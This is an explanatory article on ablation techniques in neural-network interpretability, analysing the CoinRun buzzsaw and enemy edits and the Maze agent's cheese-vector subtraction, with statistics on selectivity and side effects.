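| Edit | Buzzsaw present: (2, 1) becomes | No buzzsaw: (1.4, 0.2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
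| Project out (3, 4) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Set both channels to zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Set both channels to their mean | (1.46, 0.28) | (1.46, 0.28) |
| Copy both channels from a random observation | (1.4, 0.2), or (2, 1) one time in ten | (1.4, 0.2), or (2, 1) one time in ten |
| Subtract the difference (0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Zero an ideal autoencoder feature | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.4, 0.2) |

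Setting a channel to zero is called *zero ablation*. Zeroing the whole channel has the same effect as the weight edit with a one-hot direction. But a researcher who knows where a buzzsaw is could instead zero the channel only around it and leave the agent's response to other buzzsaws intact. The area may have to be fairly large, because a single pixel can affect up to 12 by 12 positions in layer 2b, or 144 of the 1,024 in each grid.

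Zero represents "no buzzsaw" well only if the channel is normally at zero when there is no buzzsaw. That is plausible for a CoinRun channel that responds to buzzsaws alone, because layer 2b outputs zero wherever its total is negative. In one observation that the researchers picked as an illustration, ten of about 4,000 combinations of position and feature accounted for over 80% of the total absolute attribution. This is weak evidence that channels are usually at zero, since an activation can be large and still get a small attribution. For the feature that responds to both buzzsaws and platforms, zero would also mean "no platform".

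The first channel in the invented example is 1.4 without a buzzsaw and 2 with one, so it is never near zero. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0, 2 - a_1)$ and makes the agent more likely to run ahead. It outputs 0.6 without a buzzsaw and 0 with one. If a researcher zeroes the channel, the unit outputs 2, more than three times its normal maximum. The unit's weights were trained while the channel always supplied at least 1.4, and zeroing removes that constant amount as well as the information about buzzsaws.

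Most research on replacement values concerns language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether circuits in these models are necessary and specific. Its main experiments use zero ablation, but it acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output, so it repeats them with mean values to see whether the findings depend on this choice.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why replacing a component's output with zero can do more damage than replacing it with its mean. In large language models, every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. Zeroing a component irrelevant to the task can shift that total and disturb later components that do matter. When the paper reduced a model to the components needed for one task, more of them had to be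 kept under zero ablation than under mean ablation to maintain good performance. The maze agent's shortcuts also create a running total, so the argument applies to it fairly directly. In the CoinRun agent, a wrong value can still disturb the next layer, but it can't bypass that layer.

### Using the mean or another observation

*Mean ablation* replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of observations. *Resampling ablation* replaces it with the activation from another observation. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), another study of language models, both methods keep a model closer to its usual activations than setting them to zero does. They remove information that varies across the reference set and keep information that is constant.

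Lillian and colleagues saw a constant drift in the wire-loop controller after they zeroed a group of neurons. Those neurons may have supplied a constant push that balanced a push from elsewhere. If so, replacing each neuron's output with its mean would have preserved that push, and any remaining errors would have come from losing information about the image.

The mean depends on which observations are averaged. If one in ten has a buzzsaw at this position, the mean is (1.46, 0.28), close to the value for "no buzzsaw". If half did, it would be (1.7, 0.6), halfway between the values for presence and absence. Averaging only observations without buzzsaws would give (1.4, 0.2), but the researcher would have to know which observations those are.

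The mean can also be taken separately for each position instead of over the whole channel. In CoinRun, separate means would put an average speed reading in the top left corner, where the speed squares are, while a single mean would put the same number there as everywhere else. Separate means need enough data at each position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives an extreme case from language models. If only one text in the reference set is long enough to reach a certain position, the "mean" there is that text's own activation, so it still identifies the text.

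A mean can also go into the weights permanently. Let $\mu$ be the average of $v \cdot a / |v|^2$, the amount of $v$ present in the activations. A researcher can project out $v$ as before and change the next layer's bias to

$$b' = b + \mu \sum_j K_j^T v .$$

This gives the same result as replacing $a$ with $Pa + \mu v$ at every position. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.22, and $(0.8, -0.6) + 0.22 \times (3, 4) = (1.46, 0.28)$, which is again the mean. The layer's patch is incomplete at the edges of the grid, so the correction would be slightly wrong there. The CoinRun edit did not include this correction.

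*Optimal ablation for interpretability* also tests a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss, its error on the task. Any remaining damage isn't due to a poor choice of constant, because no other constant would do better. But when the goal is to remove a response, this method could hide whether the removal worked. For example, the constant that lets a CoinRun agent finish the most levels might make it jump all the time, which would get it past objects it no longer responds to.

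Resampling uses values that the network actually produced on another observation, but those values also reflect whatever else was in that observation. If the researcher copies a whole channel from a random CoinRun frame, the agent may react to a buzzsaw that isn't on its screen. To remove the response to buzzsaws, the researcher should copy from a frame that contains none, ideally the same frame redrawn without the buzzsaw.

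Mini and colleagues tested what 11 channels of the maze agent carried by resampling them, which means replacing their values with those from another maze. They then checked whether the agent's most likely action changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the top right corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carried the cheese's position, but they also influenced the agent in some other way, which any edit that overwrites them would disturb. Resampling is a poor way to make an agent ignore cheese, because copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere makes the network behave as if the cheese were in that other place.

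### Subtracting the difference that the object makes

The difference $\Delta$ between the activations with and without an object, which can help to find a feature, can also serve as the edit. In general form,

$$A'(x) = A(x) + \alpha \Delta,$$

where $\alpha = -1$ subtracts the difference once. Unlike a projection, this subtracts a fixed amount, however much of the feature is present. In the example it turns (2, 1) into (1.4, 0.2), exactly the activations without a buzzsaw. But if there was no buzzsaw to begin with, it produces (0.8, −0.6). The same thing happens with a buzzsaw present if $\alpha$ is −2.

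Subtracting $\Delta$ is informative when the researcher restricts it to some channels or reuses one difference in other situations. If the researcher recomputed $\Delta$ for every frame and subtracted it from a whole layer, the result would be $A(x_{\text{without}})$. In a network with no memory and no route around that layer, this is the same as not drawing the object, so the researcher would learn nothing new about the network.

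Mini and colleagues did the latter, computing $\Delta$ once per maze, with the mouse on its starting square, and subtracting this "cheese vector" at every step the mouse then took. They describe it as a custom bias term, because it adds a constant to each activation. Unlike an ordinary convolutional bias, it can have a different value at each of the 16 by 16 positions in all 128 channels. It therefore acts where the cheese is and has little or no effect far away. Subtracting the vector reduced the agent's pull towards the cheese, and they report that a vector from one maze also works in others with the cheese in the same location.

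The subtraction is exact only on the starting square. When the mouse gets close to the cheese, the difference the cheese makes may change, in which case the edit leaves some of the signal or removes too much. The subtraction also affects every channel the cheese affects, including any that help with something else, such as planning a route.

This approach suits Maze because the whole maze stays in view and the cheese never moves on the screen. In CoinRun the view follows the character, so a buzzsaw moves across the image as the agent runs. A fixed difference would soon be subtracted at positions the buzzsaw had left. The edit would have to move with the buzzsaw, which requires either a second detector or a second rendering of every frame. The projection needs neither, because it removes whatever amount of $v$ is present at each position.

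### Zeroing a feature of a sparse autoencoder

With a sparse autoencoder, the size of the subtraction depends on whether the feature is active. In the example, one of the autoencoder's directions could be $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, multiplied by a coefficient of 1 when there is a buzzsaw and 0 otherwise. Setting the coefficient to 0 turns (2, 1) into (1.4, 0.2) when there is a buzzsaw and leaves (1.4, 0.2) unchanged when there isn't.

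The projection subtracts twice as much from (2, 1) as the autoencoder does, even though both remove the same direction. Part of the ordinary background also lies along $v$, and the projection removes it along with the buzzsaw's contribution. The autoencoder can separate the two because its encoder includes a threshold. Its coefficient, $z = \max(0,\ 1.25\, a_2 - 0.25)$, is 1 for (2, 1) and 0 for (1.4, 0.2).

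There are two ways to put this into practice. One is to replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, leaving out the unwanted feature. But reconstructions are imperfect, so this changes the network even before any feature is missing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, worked with networks that turn photographs into lists of numbers. In two of the three settings, the reconstructions missed about 10% of the variance in the layer. Li removed features by the other method, which subtracts only the feature's own contribution from the original activations:

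$$h' = h - \alpha\, z_k\, d_k .$$

Here $z_k$ is the coefficient of feature $k$, $d_k$ is its direction, and $\alpha$ converts from the autoencoder's scale back to the network's (it isn't the strength setting from the difference method). The edit leaves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct unchanged. With a top-K autoencoder, the researcher should zero the coefficient after selecting the $K$ largest, because otherwise another feature would take its place.

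The edit acts only at positions where the feature is active, and it removes everything the feature represents there. DuPlessie's Ms. Pacman feature represents both power-ups and edible ghosts, so the edit would remove what it encodes about both.

A more basic worry is whether the feature belongs to the network or to one training run of the autoencoder. Li trained five autoencoders in each setting from different random starting points and paired their features by how closely the directions agreed. He then removed each feature and, separately, its partner, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the error is

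$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}.$$

Li counted the removals as equivalent if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, meaning that the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Each setting had 2,560 pairs, and the share that passed ranged from 12% to 70%. No pair passed when the second autoencoder's directions stayed random.

Two features that point in the same direction can still fail as a pair because they may be active in different parts of the image. At the edited layer, the corresponding error is $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is how well the directions agree, $\rho$ is how well the patterns of activity agree, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. Even with identical directions and equal strengths ($c = r = 1$), $\rho$ has to be at least 0.875 for the error to stay within 0.25. Li added this layer error after seeing the main results.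 On the first set of test images, predictions based on it were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting.

These networks don't choose actions, so the percentages may not carry over to game-playing agents. But the method is a useful check on any claim that an agent has a single buzzsaw feature. If the agent still dodges buzzsaws after the matching feature from a second autoencoder is removed, the first result may depend heavily on how the first autoencoder divided up the activations.

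### Unnatural activations

Training only shapes how later layers respond to activations that occur in training. Their response to other activations, such as (0.8, −0.6), is a by-product and may be harmless or extreme. An edited agent can therefore hit a buzzsaw either because it lacks information about the buzzsaw or because the edit produced activations that make it act strangely in general.

An edit can combine values that are each common but never occur together. In the example, copying only the second channel from a frame without a buzzsaw changes (2, 1) to (2, 0.2), so the first channel indicates a buzzsaw while the second indicates none. Copying all the affected channels from the same redrawn frame avoids this conflict. But the more channels the edit includes, the closer it comes to simply hiding the object, and the less researchers learn from it about any particular channel.

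Trying several replacement values helps separate the two explanations. If buzzsaw deaths rise by a similar amount with zeros, means and values from redrawn frames, the lost information is the more likely cause, because these edits put the network in quite different states. If only zero ablation has an effect, the choice of zero is the first thing to suspect. Another control is to remove an unrelated direction of similar strength, which also disturbs the activations but should leave the response to buzzsaws intact.

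Counting deaths by cause also helps, since strange activations would probably make an agent worse at several things. But this isn't conclusive. If buzzsaws are the hazard that most often requires a jump, a strange activation that makes the agent jump less often could still cause mostly buzzsaw deaths.

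## What did the CoinRun edits do, and what did the agents' failures show?

In 2020 the CoinRun researchers made two separate edits to the weights of the same trained agent. One edit projected out a direction that responded to buzzsaws, and the other projected out a direction that responded to enemies moving left. They ran the original agent and both edited agents on 10,000 levels each, and sorted the failures by the object the agent had hit. They also ran the original agent on 10,000 levels with buzzsaws that were invisible but still deadly. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure.

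| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.73% |
| Buzzsaw edit | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 13.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy edit | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% | 6.09% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 32.35% |

Per 10,000 levels, the buzzsaw edit increased deaths by buzzsaw from 37 to 1,276, and the enemy edit increased collisions with left-moving enemies from 16 to 469. The edited agents still finished 87% and 94% of their levels, respectively.

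### Why the cause of each failure matters

The total number of failures would have been a poor test of whether the researchers had found a buzzsaw detector. The buzzsaw edit multiplied failures by 18, but many other kinds of damage could do the same, such as an edit that made the agent jump too late. If the edit had just made the agent clumsier, so that every kind of failure became 18 times as common, we would expect about 661 deaths by buzzsaw, 286 collisions with left-moving enemies, 215 with right-moving enemies, and 143 other failures. The actual counts were 1,276, 16, 8 and 5. Both sets add up to 1,305, so the total would be the same whether the agent was clumsy or overlooked buzzsaws.

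The enemy edit is good evidence that the buzzsaw edit specifically impaired the agent's response to buzzsaws. Buzzsaws already caused half of the original agent's failures, so they might be the hazard that requires the most precise control. In that case, slight damage anywhere in the network would show up first as more buzzsaw deaths, and the enemy edit should have caused more of them too. But it left buzzsaw deaths at 36 while increasing collisions with left-moving enemies 29-fold.

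Neuroscientists call this pattern a *double dissociation*, in which damage in one place impairs one ability but spares another, and damage elsewhere does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe it as the gold standard for showing that two functions rely on separable mechanisms.

They also found that the result can depend on how researchers choose the part to remove. They trained networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and compared two that require quite different computations. Their index of double dissociation rises with selective impairment and falls with collateral damage. In networks that used a smoothed version of the rule that replaces negative totals with zero, removing selected units scored 0.59. In networks that used an S-shaped function instead, removing units scored 0.00, but removing weighted combinations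 of units scored up to 0.47. The CoinRun network replaces negative totals with zero, and its buzzsaw and enemy directions were each close to a single channel, so it may have been relatively easy to edit this way.

### Did the edits spare the agent's other abilities?

The researchers concluded that neither edit had a statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. The counts for the buzzsaw edit fit this claim. Collisions with left-moving enemies stayed at 16, collisions with right-moving enemies went from 12 to 8, and other failures went from 8 to 5. But with counts this small, a fairly large change could go unnoticed.

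If an agent fails $a$ times before an edit and $b$ times after it, over the same number of levels, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two underlying rates is

$$\frac{b}{a}\, \exp\!\left(\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}}\right).$$

With $a = b = 16$, the interval runs from 0.5 to 2, so the data are compatible with the edit having halved the agent's risk of hitting left-moving enemies or nearly doubled it. Even if the edit had doubled this risk, an experiment of this size would miss the change about four times in ten.

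Adding up all the failures that didn't involve buzzsaws gives a more precise comparison. Their total fell from 36 to 29, and the interval for the ratio is 0.49 to 1.31. So the edit probably didn't increase the total by more than a third, though one kind of failure could have increased while another decreased.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% increase in collisions with left-moving enemies, the study would have needed to test each agent on about 180,000 levels. That is feasible in a simulated game. An agent trained by Cobbe and colleagues met about 2 million different levels in only about an eighth as many time steps as the agent in the 2020 study trained for.

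Failure counts are also a coarse measure for an agent that finishes over 99% of its levels. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes the same problem in GPT-2, a small language model that got 99.5% of answers right on a copying task. Removing one of the model's components could make the right answer less probable without changing the score, as long as that answer was still the most probable one. Huang therefore measured the right answer's probability.

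In CoinRun, the equivalent would be the probability of jumping as an enemy approaches, or the distance by which the agent clears it. An edit could reduce both quite a lot before causing any extra collisions. Failure counts also don't measure hesitation, needless jumps or extra time taken to reach the coin, which would be side effects too.

Huang's results also show that a claim of specificity can weaken with further testing. Removing the five components that mattered most for copying hurt copying more than it hurt an unrelated arithmetic task, but about 8% of randomly chosen sets of five produced at least as large a difference (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance, the difference shrank by more than half, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it (p = 0.274).

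The CoinRun results for buzzsaws are far clearer, but they include no random control. A possible control is to remove each of the 32 channels of layer 2b in turn and sort the resulting failures by cause. If several other channels also produced hundreds of buzzsaw deaths and few other failures, the chosen direction would be less unusual than it looks.

### The extra collisions with right-moving enemies

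The claim of no other effects fits the enemy edit less well. Collisions with right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97. The interval for the ratio runs from about 4 to 15, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a trillion. Whether the increase counts as a side effect depends on what caused it.

The researchers attributed the extra collisions with right-moving enemies to enemies changing direction. The edited agent may overlook an approaching enemy that turns around just before they touch, so the collision counts as one with a right-moving enemy. The agent would then still respond normally to right-moving enemies, but sometimes too late. The edit caused 453 extra collisions with left-moving enemies and 85 with right-moving ones, so about one in six of the extra collisions would have to follow a turn. That is plausible for enemies that pace back and forth, but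 the failure counts don't include how often enemies turned that close to the agent.

The other possibility is that the removed feature also helped the agent detect right-moving enemies. Enemies have white trails whichever way they move, so a channel that responds mainly to left-moving enemies may respond weakly to right-moving ones. The weak response wouldn't appear among the dataset examples, so the feature would still get the label "enemy moving left".

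General damage to the agent is a less likely explanation, because deaths by buzzsaw went from 37 to 36 and other failures from 8 to 7. The edit seems to have mainly affected how the agent handled enemies.

This is an example of a problem that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes as confusing causal relevance with causal role. An ablation can show that part of a network matters for some behaviour and still be compatible with several accounts of what that part does. The paper recommends working out where those accounts make different predictions and intervening there.

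Because the agent has no memory, its network gives the same output for a given frame whether an enemy has just turned or has been moving right for a long time. This allows a direct test. A researcher could collect frames with a right-moving enemy close to the agent and no left-moving enemy in view, run the original and edited networks on them, and compare the probability of jumping. The edit should hardly change these probabilities if turning enemies explain all the extra collisions, but the edited network should react less strongly to the enemy if the feature was shared.

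Researchers could also test this during play by changing the game so that enemies never turn while the agent is near them, then counting collisions again. Or they could check, for each collision with a right-moving enemy, which way the enemy was moving over the previous few steps. Both explanations could be partly right. If so, the collisions that remain when enemies don't turn would indicate how much the shared feature contributed.

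The researchers published no run with invisible enemies, so we can't tell whether 469 collisions mean the agent was almost completely blind to left-moving enemies or only slightly blind.

### How blind was the agent to buzzsaws?

For buzzsaws, the researchers did have such a comparison. The edited agent died on buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels, but that doesn't make it 13% blind. An agent that can't see buzzsaws at all will still finish many levels, because some levels have no buzzsaw in its path and it will jump over others by luck. The value for complete blindness is therefore the 32.20% of levels in which the original agent died on invisible buzzsaws, and its ordinary rate of 0.37% is the value for normal vision. The edited agent's position between them is

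$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} = \frac{12.39}{31.83} \approx 0.39 .$$

So the edit produced about 39% of full blindness. With 10,000 levels per run, the sampling error is two or three percentage points.

An edited agent could die in more levels than the 32.20% in the invisible-buzzsaw run, which serves as the benchmark. This could happen if the edit made the agent run towards buzzsaws, for example because later layers now treated them like coins. A score of 100% therefore shows that the agent died as often as one that couldn't see buzzsaws, but not necessarily for the same reason.

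The 39% also refers to levels, not to individual buzzsaws. Suppose a blind agent hits each buzzsaw with probability 1/2 and an edited agent hits each with probability 1/4, half as often. In a level with three buzzsaws, the blind agent dies with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 88%, and the edited agent with probability 1 − (3/4)³ = 58%. The edited agent dies in 66% as many levels as the blind agent, so it looks 66% blind when measured by levels.

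We can estimate the size of this effect by converting each failure probability $p$ into the cumulative risk $-\ln(1-p)$, which adds up over independent encounters. This risk is 0.004 for normal play, 0.137 for the edited agent and 0.389 for invisible buzzsaws. If all levels are equally dangerous, the edited agent is about 35% of the way from normal play to blindness to buzzsaws. If only half of the levels had buzzsaws in the agent's path, the figure would be about 28%. So 39% is probably a slight overestimate of how thorough the edit was.

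### Failures that an early death hides

A CoinRun level ends at the first collision, so an agent that dies on a buzzsaw near the start never meets the enemies further on. An edit could therefore make an agent worse at dodging enemies without increasing enemy collisions, because the agent reaches fewer enemies.

Medical statisticians call this *competing risks*. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients*, a paper on fractures, explains that in such models the first event prevents researchers from observing the others. A patient who dies in the first year can't have a fracture in the second, so a deadlier disease can appear to reduce fractures.

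The run with invisible buzzsaws seems to show this effect. The original agent's network was unchanged, but its failures from all other causes fell from 36 to 15. About 32% of levels now ended at a buzzsaw, so if the other dangers were spread evenly over the levels, at least 24 of the 36 failures should have remained. The difference between 24 and 15 could be chance, or it could arise because the levels that end at a buzzsaw are probably also the ones with the most enemies. Cobbe and colleagues describe how each level's difficulty, from 1 to 3, affects both the number of sections and the frequency of obstacles. Another possible reason is that an agent that doesn't see a buzzsaw doesn't jump away from it into an enemy.

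This changes how many other failures to expect from an edit that affects only the agent's response to buzzsaws. The edited agent was 39% of the way from normal play to play with invisible buzzsaws, so its other failures should have fallen by about 39% of the drop from 36 to 15. That would leave about 28, and it had 29. The counts are small and the interpolation is crude, but the comparison gives no sign that early deaths were hiding a serious side effect.

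A better solution is to count collisions in proportion to exposure. Medical researchers often use the *cause-specific hazard*, the rate of one kind of event among those who could still have it. *Competing risks and the clinical community* explains that patients who have already had an event of any kind no longer count as at risk.

For CoinRun, the researchers could divide each agent's enemy collisions by the number of enemies it encountered. If the original agent met 20,000 enemies and hit 16, and an edited agent met only 17,000 and also hit 16, the edited agent's collision rate would be 18% higher. Alternatively, the researchers could record collisions with buzzsaws but let the level continue, so that every agent had a chance to meet every hazard.

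### What was still detecting the buzzsaws?

The edited agent died on buzzsaws much less often than an agent that couldn't see them, so its network must still have been receiving information about many of them. That information must have come from the pixels of the buzzsaws themselves, because any clue in their surroundings, such as a type of platform that tends to have buzzsaws nearby, would have helped just as much when the buzzsaws were invisible. It also had to pass through layer 2b, since the network has no connections that bypass it. The edit removed one direction from a 32-dimensional space, and the other 31 dimensions evidently still carried part of the signal.

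One candidate is the feature that responds to both buzzsaws and platforms. Removing it might make the agent blinder to buzzsaws, but would probably make it worse at handling platforms. When the researchers tried repeating the editing procedure, they could reach only about 50% blindness, which corresponds to dying on a buzzsaw in about 16% of levels, before the edits affected the agent's other abilities. This would fit the platform explanation, but they didn't specify which abilities suffered, so the link is a guess. They described these attempts as brief, and a more careful choice of directions might have done better.

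Removing one direction took the agent 39% of the way to blindness, so the network's redundancy was only partial. If two features had been exact duplicates and either was enough to trigger a jump, removing one would have had almost no effect.

This could happen in at least two ways. Different features might cover different buzzsaws, such as those at different distances from the agent. Or later layers might add up evidence from several features, so that without one of them the total is sometimes too small to trigger a jump in time. A researcher could test this by having the edited agent replay the same levels many times, randomly sampling its actions anew each time. If it keeps dying at the same buzzsaws and reliably clears the rest, the features probably cover different cases. If it sometimes clears and sometimes hits the same buzzsaw, the second explanation is more likely.

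Removing features separately and then together would also help. Hu and colleagues discuss a mouse experiment that used this approach to study a brain area that prepares movements. When the experimenters briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended, so apparently each side could restore the other.

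The corresponding CoinRun experiment would remove the pure buzzsaw direction alone, the mixed buzzsaw-and-platform direction alone, and then both together. If removing both increased buzzsaw deaths by much more than the two separate removals combined, each feature would have been partly making up for the loss of the other.

The 61% figure doesn't necessarily measure how much the other routes contributed in the original network. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers remove parts of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate for some of the damage, by an amount that varies with the input. Similarly, a feature that adds little while the main detector is working could become decisive once the detector is gone.

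### Chosen through the value function, tested through the policy

The researchers found the buzzsaw direction from attributions of the value estimate, but the failure counts measure only the policy's behavior. The extra deaths therefore show that the policy also depended on this feature, which those attributions alone couldn't have established.

The mismatch may also help explain why the edit only partly blinded the agent. Estimating the chance of success mostly requires detecting that a buzzsaw is ahead, but clearing it also requires locating it exactly and timing the jump. Channels that supply those details could have small value attributions, so the search could miss them. A researcher could test this by computing attributions for the policy outputs instead, removing the buzzsaw directions that affect jumping, and comparing the resulting blindness with 39%.

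The value estimate could provide a separate test of the edit. In the frame where the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for one time step. If the buzzsaw direction represented that mistake, the edited network's estimate should drop much less in the same frame. That would be good evidence that the direction represents apparent buzzsaws in general. Failure counts can't provide this evidence because the mistake was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

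### A comparison with language models

How unusual is it for an ablation to be this selective? In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, researchers measured something similar for five language models and six tasks, such as addition and answering science questions. For each task, they looked for the parts of the model with the largest attributions and kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. They then set these parts to zero and measured accuracy on every task. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$. The *specificity gap* for task $A$ is

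$$\Delta_A^A - \operatorname{mean}_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B .$$

A gap near zero means that removing any other task's circuit does as much harm as removing the task's own.

For circuits of large components, each containing many neurons, the average gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the attribution method. For circuits of individual neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points. The large components had mostly passed an easier test, which was whether removing them did more harm than removing the same number of random components. But they mattered about as much for the other tasks as for the task itself.

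By the same formula, the CoinRun gaps are 12.4 points for buzzsaws and 4.5 points for left-moving enemies. Their sizes aren't comparable with those for language models, because even complete blindness to buzzsaws lowers the agent's performance by only about 32 points. Damage to the other ability is more useful to compare, and it was close to zero for both edits. Each CoinRun edit removed roughly one channel of one layer, so it makes sense that the edits behaved more like the neuron circuits than like the large components.

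The neuron circuits had a different weakness. At the median, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in a given example belonged to the circuit for the whole task, compared with 78 to 89% for the large components. The CoinRun study couldn't have detected this kind of variation between examples because it described every frame with the same few directions. After one direction was removed, the agent could still dodge some buzzsaws, as we would expect if different channels matter for different buzzsaws.

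In the language models, the circuits found also depended heavily on the attribution method. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits that overlapped less than the circuits one of those methods found for two different tasks. The CoinRun researchers used only one method, so it is unclear whether another would have led them to the same channel.

### Has anyone repeated the edits?

There appears to be no published replication of the CoinRun edits as of late 2026. The closest later work on the game is *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which compares five kinds of agents using attribution maps and reconstructed images. Those agents trained on only ten levels, for 1 million time steps, so if the diversity hypothesis is right, they are unlikely to have a clean buzzsaw detector to remove.

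Researchers have begun replicating experiments on a different kind of weight editing. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats experiments in which a large language model reads the weights of small game-playing networks and proposes repairs. It argues that replication adds things a single demonstration lacks, including repeated attempts, controls that could expose a wrong answer, and grading rules set before anyone sees the data.

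The CoinRun edits would benefit from all three. They were made to one network, with one published result per feature, so the 39% could be typical of agents trained this way or peculiar to this one. The researchers released the weights of the original and edited agents, and of the 14 agents that they had trained on between 100 and 100,000 levels. Someone could look for a buzzsaw direction in each of those agents, remove it, and sort the failures by cause. This would show how much the result varies between networks. It would also test the diversity hypothesis without relying on judgements of which features look interpretable. If the hypothesis is right, selective blindness should be much easier to produce in the agents trained on the most levels.

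## Can an agent be made to ignore the thing it was rewarded for?

An agent that ignores buzzsaws can still run towards the coin. In Maze, the cheese is the only source of reward, so an agent that ignored it might have nothing left to head for. The agent that Mini and colleagues edited still had somewhere to go, because it often walked to the top right corner of the maze even when the cheese was elsewhere.

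### The corner and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues had trained this agent with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It has no memory, and at every step it receives an image of the whole maze. The program surrounds smaller mazes with wall to fill the 25 by 25 grid.

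The agent's goal misgeneralisation shows only when the cheese is outside the training region. But it must have learned more than going to the top right, because in training it still had to find the cheese once it reached the 5 by 5 region. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent with the cheese always in the corner square. That agent didn't need to detect cheese. According to Turner, who supervised the editing project, it never goes out of its way to get any, so it has no response to remove.

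The mazes have no loops, so exactly one route connects any two squares. The routes from the start to the cheese and to the top right corner often share their first stretch, then separate at a square called the *decision square*. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and we can't tell from the agent's path which of the two it was heading for.

Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and a regression on three distances predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer to the top right corner, fewer steps from the decision square, or closer to that square in a straight line, ignoring walls. Distance from the corner mattered most. Removing it from the regression lowered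 accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one point. In one maze, the agent made a detour of four squares for cheese near the corner. In another, it passed up cheese two squares from its starting point.

The effect of straight-line distance would be odd if it's real, since the agent can't walk through walls. But straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square have a correlation of 0.89, so the regression can't separate their effects well. Mini and colleagues compared 13 agents, each trained with a different cheese region, and in four of them the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero or had the opposite sign. The researchers are more cautious about this factor than about the number of steps.

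Saying that the agent goes to either the cheese or the corner is also a simplification. In some mazes it goes to neither, and in one it settles in a dead end well below the top right region.

### Subtracting the cheese vector

The researchers subtracted the cheese vector from a layer about halfway through the network in 100 mazes and measured the agent's move probabilities at the decision square. The median probability of moving towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of moving towards the corner rose by a similar amount, and the probabilities of other moves, such as turning back or standing still, hardly changed. The probability of moving towards the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

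We can put this on the same kind of scale as the partial blindness in CoinRun. Let $P_{\text{none}}$ be the probability of the same move when the maze contains no cheese. Then the degree of blindness at the decision square is

$$\frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{edited}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{none}}} = \frac{0.81 - 0.03}{0.81 - P_{\text{none}}} .$$

Since $P_{\text{none}}$ can't be negative, this is at least 0.78/0.81, or 96%. The figure is rough because it treats medians as if they came from a single typical maze. The buzzsaw edit reached 39%. The main reason for the gap is probably that the buzzsaw edit removed one direction among 32, while the cheese vector covers whatever the cheese changes in all 128 channels of its layer. Using the cheese vector is more thorough, but we learn less from it about which parts of the network mattered.

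The value could also be above 100%, which would mean that the edited agent avoids the cheese. To check for this, Mini and colleagues compared the edited agent with the original agent in the same maze without cheese. For each agent, they drew a map with an arrow on every free square showing which way the policy tended to move. The two maps were almost identical in several mazes but visibly different in a few others. The researchers concluded that hiding the cheese describes the subtraction's effect well, but not completely. They compared the maps by eye, so there is no average difference to compare with the 96%.

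Such a large change could also come from general damage to the network. To test this, Mini and colleagues added random numbers about the same size as the entries in the cheese vector. The resulting policy was incoherent, with small arrows pointing in all directions, whereas the agent with the cheese vector subtracted still walked competently to the top right.

Random numbers are a weak control because they disturb the whole grid, while the cheese vector is concentrated around the cheese. A better control is a real cheese vector applied in the wrong place. The vector from maze 0 had no effect in maze 3, where the cheese is in a different position. This suggests that an ordinary cheese vector doesn't do much harm by itself. But maze 3 is only 5 squares wide, so the vector may have fallen mostly on the surrounding wall, where a disturbance is unlikely to matter.

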